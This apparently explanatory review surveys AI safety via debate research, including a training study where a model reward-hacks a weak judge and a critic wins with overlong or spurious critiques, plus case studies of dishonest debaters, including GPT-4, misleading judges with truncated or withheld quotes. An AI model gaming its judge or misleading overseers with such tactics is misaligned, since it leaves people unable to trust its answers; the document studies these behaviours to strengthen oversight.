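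Language models that judged the same debates gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate was no better than consultancy.

Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to hold true or false beliefs about each topic. When given false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. The instructions told judges to answer from their assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so the judge may have understood the arguments and still answered from that perspective.

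They explain the difference between people and models by arguing that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models probably knew most of these facts from training, while people did not. If so, the human result doesn't really test debate without an information gap. The experimenters hid no document, but the debaters still knew facts that the judges didn't know and couldn't check.

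### Training with nothing hidden

The newest training experiment also removes the hidden text. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker, frozen model as judge. In the baseline, the model earned a reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. In debate, a second copy of the model critiqued the solution before the judge decided, and this copy earned more when the judge rejected the solution. The experimenters used the correct answers only to measure the results.

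The baseline model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept most of what it had learned. The accuracy of the model's solutions to new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. The decline after the peak matters more than the small difference at the peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

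The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured. The experimenters stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit cut short some explanations that might have helped. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions improved but critics learned to win with spurious objections. So a trained critic can protect a weak judge, but only if the rules stop the critic from exploiting the judge itself.

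### Is it only a way of passing on text?

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Kenton and colleagues object that debate may have helped judges in the hidden-story experiments only by showing them more of the story. They note that Khan and colleagues' judges gained nothing from extra rounds and did better with quotes alone. A search tool that returned the best passage for each answer might have done as well. Kenton and colleagues add that a tool for certifying evidence may have no equivalent when people supervise superhuman systems. For example, a string matcher can't confirm that a research plan will work.

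The reply is that hiding a story is a practical way to give debaters an advantage over the judge on questions with known answers. Radhakrishnan expected gaps in ability to matter more in the long run, but thought that gaps in information plausibly involve similar dynamics and would be easier to get working with 2023 models.

The 2026 experiments show that researchers can create a known gap with known answers without hiding the source, which contradicts a stronger version of the reply that says hiding it is the only way. Automatic tests and puzzle solutions supply the answers, and researchers can measure the gap by having each model solve the problems alone. Hiding a text still gives them control over the gap. Carro and colleagues' model judges already knew most of the answers, which left debate little room to help them.

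The evidence on the hidden-story experiments favours the objection. Whenever researchers compared debates between language models with and without replies, the replies added little or nothing, and most of the advantage over consultancy came from seeing both sides' evidence. Success with a hidden text is also a poor predictor of success without one, since Gemini 1.0 Pro gained from debate when there was a hidden text but not clearly when there wasn't.

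But the objection can't explain the gains on code and puzzles, or the protection against reward hacking in mathematics, because in those tasks the judge could already see the whole problem and the proposed solution. In the successful pairs on code and puzzles, the judge became about as good as the critic at spotting incorrect solutions. The critic gave the judge the results of work that the judge could in principle have done but hadn't managed alone, which is much closer to what Irving and colleagues had in mind.

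Finding the right passage can also be the whole task. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 paper lists summaries of long documents and of coding agents' activity among the tasks that have no answer key. A person supervising this work may understand every line but have time to read only a few. The hidden-story experiments are a fairly direct test of her situation, where the main danger is that someone shows her the wrong lines.

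## How dishonest debaters mislead with authentic quotes

Michael and colleagues reviewed every human debate and consultancy in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and tried to work out why. They also published transcripts, some chosen for interest and others at random. The transcripts show where each quote appears in the story, and opponents often quoted the words that came next, so a reader can see how authentic quotes led a judge to the wrong answer.

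### 49 wrong verdicts

Four members of the team sorted the mistakes by cause, and one mistake could have several causes. The paper gives only percentages, but these and the number of sessions imply 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. The table leaves out causes that have little to do with evidence, such as badly written questions.

| Cause | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
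|---|---|---|
| Honest side didn't use important evidence | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
| Dishonest side played on the judge's false intuition | 7 (29%) | 6 (24%) |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 13 (52%) |

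Michael and colleagues count the two kinds of early stopping together, for a total of eight debates, or 33%. The 52% figure understates the role of hidden evidence in consultancy. If about half of the 96 consultants were dishonest, their 40% success rate means about 19 deceptions succeeded, and hidden evidence played a part in 13 of them.

Michael and colleagues take these figures as a good sign for debate. Honest debaters should overlook less evidence as they become more skilled, whereas more skilled consultants should get better at hiding it. But the paper acknowledges that dishonest debaters would improve too. Some correct verdicts may have depended on a dishonest debater missing a better lie. Missed lies are hard to find in a transcript, because a reader would have to invent the better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

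The counts have other weaknesses. The people who sorted the mistakes had taken part in the experiment and knew the right answers, and a quote that looks essential in hindsight might not have changed the verdict. They sorted only the wrong verdicts, so the table doesn't show how risky each behaviour is. In one of the five randomly chosen human debates, for example, the judge stopped after a single round, 99% sure, and was right.

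### A story in eight sentences

An invented story can show everything that a judge would normally not see.

> Ilse kept the only key to the colony's seed store. The doctor warned her that the last sack of wheat was rotten and would kill anyone who ate it. She made him promise not to tell the others. That night, Tobin saw her carry the sack towards the traders' ship. The ship left at dawn. Tobin told everyone that she had sold their wheat. Nobody asked Ilse what she had done. Behind the landing field, the ashes of the sack were still warm.

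The question is what Ilse did with the last sack. The true answer is that she burned it, and the false answer is that she sold it to the traders. Each debater may quote two passages of at most one sentence each.

The dishonest debater first quotes "That night, Tobin saw her carry the sack towards the traders' ship." The judge, who knows nothing else, makes the obvious inference that Ilse was taking the wheat to the traders. The debater then quotes "she had sold their wheat". The program verifies this quote because the words appear in the story. They are part of Tobin's accusation, but the judge now reads them as fact.

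The honest debater can answer both quotes with the sentence about the ashes, because Ilse can't have sold a sack she burned. He can use his other quote to show the whole sentence about Tobin.

Now suppose the debaters write their first speeches at the same time, and the honest one uses both of his quotes, the doctor's warning and the promise, to explain why Ilse would destroy the wheat. He has no quotes left for the ashes, so he can only describe them in his own words. The dishonest debater replies that there is no fire anywhere in the story, and the judge can't check. The dishonest debater could also have quoted the promise herself and said that "him" was the captain of the traders' ship.

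The honest debater has a harder task if no single sentence settles the question. Suppose the story doesn't mention the ashes, but three clues in different chapters point to a fire: some lamp oil is missing, Ilse's coat smells of smoke, and she has blisters on her fingers. Suppose also that the judge starts undecided, the sighting near the ship makes selling four times as likely as burning, and each clue doubles the odds of burning. Two clues only bring the judge back to even odds. A third would make burning twice as likely as selling, but the honest debater can reveal only two quotes. He runs out of reveals, as in the question about the majority of eleven bits, and here the dishonest side also has the strongest single piece of evidence.

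### Quotes that stop too soon

Real debaters also cut quotes short. In the story "Stalemate in Space", an official named Perat can probe people's minds. The question was whether he manipulated a woman named Evelyn or trusted her because she had fooled him, and the second answer was right. The dishonest debater quoted a sentence in which Evelyn dances for Perat, "who never took his eyes from her, nor his probe from her mind". The honest debater then quoted the words that followed, "it was not too difficult to elude the probe".

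This should have been a strong rebuttal. But in the same speech, the honest debater deliberately lied, claiming that a different woman had shot Evelyn's father. The opponent answered with quotes that placed only Perat and Evelyn at the scene. The judge ended the debate 99% sure of the wrong answer.

Something similar happened with "Jupiter's Joke", a story in which a man visits a scorpion-like people. The dishonest debater argued that their queen hated humans and quoted her asking "An earthman?" just before she flew into a rage. Her next words are "Like Pard Hoskins?", so she may have been angry about one particular man. The honest debater pointed this out, but had earlier misread where a thief hid some emeralds. The judge called that mistake a lie and was 90% sure that the dishonest debater was right.

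In both debates, the honest debater exposed the cut but lost after saying something false about another matter. This kind of error contributed to two of the 24 wrong verdicts. Punishing liars is supposed to help the honest side, but a judge can end up punishing an honest debater who misreads one page and not a dishonest debater who misleads only by choosing where to cut a quote, because the dishonest debater has said nothing false.

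### Unrepresentative passages and false explanations

A complete passage can mislead too. "The Avenger" opens just after its narrator, Robert, has killed a scientist named Peter. The question was whether Robert feels emotional about the killing or has completely embraced cold logic. The honest debater quoted the line "A tear was trickling down my cheek" from the opening scene. The dishonest debater quoted Robert calling himself a being of logic who doesn't understand hate, fear, joy or love.

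Robert really says this, but in a flashback to a time before the killing. The quote describes how he saw himself then, not how he feels in the opening scene. The honest debater could have explained the order of events in a second speech, but this was one of the cases where the judge stopped early, choosing the wrong answer after the first round because there was "likely to be no follow up".

A debater gives a false explanation by quoting a suitable passage and misdescribing what it proves. In "The Spy in the Elevator", people live in sealed buildings because a nuclear war has made the world outside radioactive. The question was why the main character never leaves his building. GPT-4, as a consultant, had to argue that he was locked in rather than afraid of radiation. It quoted lines about a spy who had taken over the elevator, which explained why the man couldn't go anywhere that morning.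 It also quoted a sentence in which someone closes an emergency door, and said this was the spy trapping him inside.

The judge noticed that the radiation seemed important and asked about it. GPT-4 replied that radiation wasn't the immediate reason he couldn't leave that day, which answered an easier question. It also quoted a line about how radioactive the world had become. The judge had the evidence for the right answer on the screen but still assigned the wrong answer a probability of 80%.

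### The passage that the judge never sees

People held both a debate and a consultancy on the same question about "The Cool War", so the two transcripts show what an opponent can add. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells weapons to two Cuban agents. The right answer is that he wants to use the agents as scapegoats, and the dishonest answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

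In the consultancy, the consultant relied on Pashkov's statement to the Cubans: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quote is authentic and seems to answer the question directly, but Pashkov is a spy talking to his customers and may not mean it. The judge was suspicious and asked what evidence a debater for the other side would use. The consultant then quoted a report that the police had arrested the Cubans, said he was out of quote space, and claimed that Pashkov had just learned of his partners' capture. He never quoted the Cubans' defence, which appears a few lines later in the story: "They say they've been framed by a fat little Russian."

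The consultant also mentioned that Pashkov pocketed an invoice from the Cubans' table, but not that Pashkov later planted it in a stolen car. The judge asked for the beginning and end of the story, but the important lines were in the middle. After 11 speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and added that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

In the debate, the honest side quoted the line about the frame-up in its first speech and the planted invoice in its third. The judge overlooked some of the first speech and put 70% on the wrong answer after one round, but ended with 99% on the right one after three.

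A judge can sometimes find a hidden passage without help from an opposing debater. In the story "Muck Man", people called changelings have their bodies altered for work on other planets. A dishonest consultant argued that the main benefit was superhuman powers and quoted several impressive examples. The judge used the position numbers to ask for the missing words between two quotes, and the consultant supplied all but seven words from the middle. When the judge insisted, the seven words turned out to be "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". A law had therefore offered convicts shorter sentences if they agreed to become changelings, and the shorter sentence was the right answer.

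The judge's confidence in the right answer rose from 60% to 90% after those seven words. But the words appeared only in the consultant's eighth speech, and this judge checked every gap. Michael and colleagues describe the success as atypical.

### Proving that something isn't there

A quote can disprove, but not prove, a claim that a story leaves something out. In "Cosmic Yo-Yo", a woman named Starre claims an asteroid, and the debate was about what gives her the right to it. The dishonest debater wrote that the asteroid's size was irrelevant and that the story never mentioned it. The honest debater, writing at the same time, quoted Starre's explanation that under common law, small asteroids belong to whoever is living on them. The judge then gave the true answer an 85% probability.

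An honest debater may also need to say that something isn't in the text. For "The Desert and the Stars", the question was about the highest position any woman holds on the planet Flamme, and the right answer was servant rather than farmer. The honest consultant could quote women working as servants, but proving that no woman farms would have required the whole story. He offered to paste all of it in five rounds, then realised he had confused 6,500 words with 6,500 characters. At 500 characters of quotes a round, it would have taken dozens of rounds. The judge believed him but noted that he could have left out key evidence.

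In feedback sessions, participants noted that a dishonest consultant could simply say there was no evidence for the other answer. There is no opponent to refute this with a quote. If the judge was suspicious, participants thought it could be better to look cooperative, as the consultant on "The Cool War" did when he quoted half of the relevant passage.

An opponent who has read the whole text makes silence informative. Suppose the judge thinks that a claim of absence is equally likely to be true or false. If it is false, the opponent finds a counterexample and quotes it with probability f. If it is true, there is nothing to quote. When the opponent quotes nothing, the probability that the claim is true becomes

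$$\frac{1}{1 + (1-f)} = \frac{1}{2-f}.$$

The judge should now be 91% confident in the claim if f is 90%, but only 67% confident if f is 50%. In consultancy, f is zero, so she stays at 50%. In the 2022 question about the bounty hunters, for example, the dishonest writer had a strong reason to quote one if the story had any.

For f to be high, the opponent has to know the story well, still have room for a quote, and get another turn. If the judge stops after one round, f is zero for anything claimed in that round. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who can't rely on their debaters fall back on deciding only when one side has positively proved its case. The judge then doesn't have to trust an opponent who might have missed something, but also learns nothing from the opponent's silence.

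### Wings

An earlier DeepMind paper, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), showed that a true quote can support a false answer even when nobody is trying to deceive. It describes GopherCite, a language model that answered questions and backed up each answer with a passage from the web. After a short period of training, the largest model copied passages perfectly about 75% of the time. The software could eliminate the remaining copying errors by restricting the model to exact text from the page while it was quoting.

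People then rated whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. On a selection of factual questions typed into Google, 80% of the answers passed both tests, compared with 67% on requests for explanations.

The model did worse on questions designed to bring out common misconceptions. *GopherCite*, a summary for general readers by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a question about what drinking Red Bull gives you. The model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, but not true.

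GopherCite had no opponent to point out that the line was advertising. Its training rewarded answers that people preferred, so a convincing quote could earn that reward whether or not the answer was true, even though nobody had instructed GopherCite to mislead people. Menick and colleagues found that it could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources, and suggested that debate might provide a training signal against this. Menick's co-authors included Irving, who had co-written the original debate proposal.

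Part of the problem differs from the one in the story experiments, because a web page can be wrong, whereas a story's narration is normally true within the story. But Menick and colleagues also observe that some claims need several pieces of evidence and an argument that connects them. A system that offers one quote for each answer can't support such claims properly, even when its sources are reliable.

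### What might stop these moves

| Remedy | Move it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Show the text around each quote | Cutting a quote short | No direct test |
| Let the judge ask questions | Withholding a passage | Tested in debates, with no benefit for human judges |
| Guarantee another reply | False explanations, false claims of absence | No direct test |
| Allow more quotes | Exploiting a rebuttal that needs several passages | Pilots only, with no reported accuracy |

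Showing more text would have worked in all three real cases of quotes that ended too soon. In "Jupiter's Joke" and "Stalemate in Space", the missing words followed almost immediately. In "The Cool War", the line about the frame-up ended about 200 characters after the consultant's quote. That is most of what a debater could quote in a turn, so the program would have to show the extra text without counting it toward the debater's limit. Showing more text wouldn't have helped with "The Avenger", where more than 5,000 words separate the tear from Robert's speech about logic. In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, everyone who saw excerpts could also read the sentences around them, so the results don't show whether this helped.

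Judges' questions seem more useful when there is no opponent. Khan and colleagues found that in debates, questions made no difference to human judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues had allowed questions after pilot debates in which nobody cleared up judges' basic misunderstandings and debaters kept returning to points they had already answered. They didn't report how accurate the judges were in those pilots.

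Participants gave more specific advice for consultancy. A judge can ask for evidence that disproves the other answer, which is harder to avoid than a request for evidence that supports that answer. She can also describe how the other answer might fit the story and see whether the consultant's attempts to refute it reveal a lie. Nobody has compared judges who use these methods with judges who don't.

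Michael and colleagues suggest preventing early stopping by requiring another round whenever the judge wants to stop after the first one or has just changed sides. Even if this had corrected all eight debates with early stopping, accuracy would have risen only from 84% to about 90%. The gain would probably be smaller, because several of those debates may have had other problems, and an extra round can also lead a judge to abandon a correct answer. Khan and colleagues found that longer debates didn't help model judges, but those debates had a fixed length, so they don't show what happens when a judge is about to stop too soon.

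Even if debaters get another reply, one of them still speaks last. After the opening speeches, Michael and colleagues' debaters spoke in turn, and the judge of "Stalemate in Space" wondered whether one debater seemed better only because she read that debater's speech second. If the last speaker can introduce a new quote, the other side can't show the judge the text that follows it. Limiting the final speech to replies, with no new evidence, would avoid this, but none of these experiments tried it.

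A larger quote limit is the obvious remedy for scattered evidence, and Michael and colleagues tried several limits in their pilots. Shorter limits sometimes made it hard to make a complete argument, while debaters didn't always use all of the longer ones. With the final limit, debaters left about a quarter of it unused on average. The limit may have mattered in particular debates, but honest debaters often had room for another quote and didn't use it.
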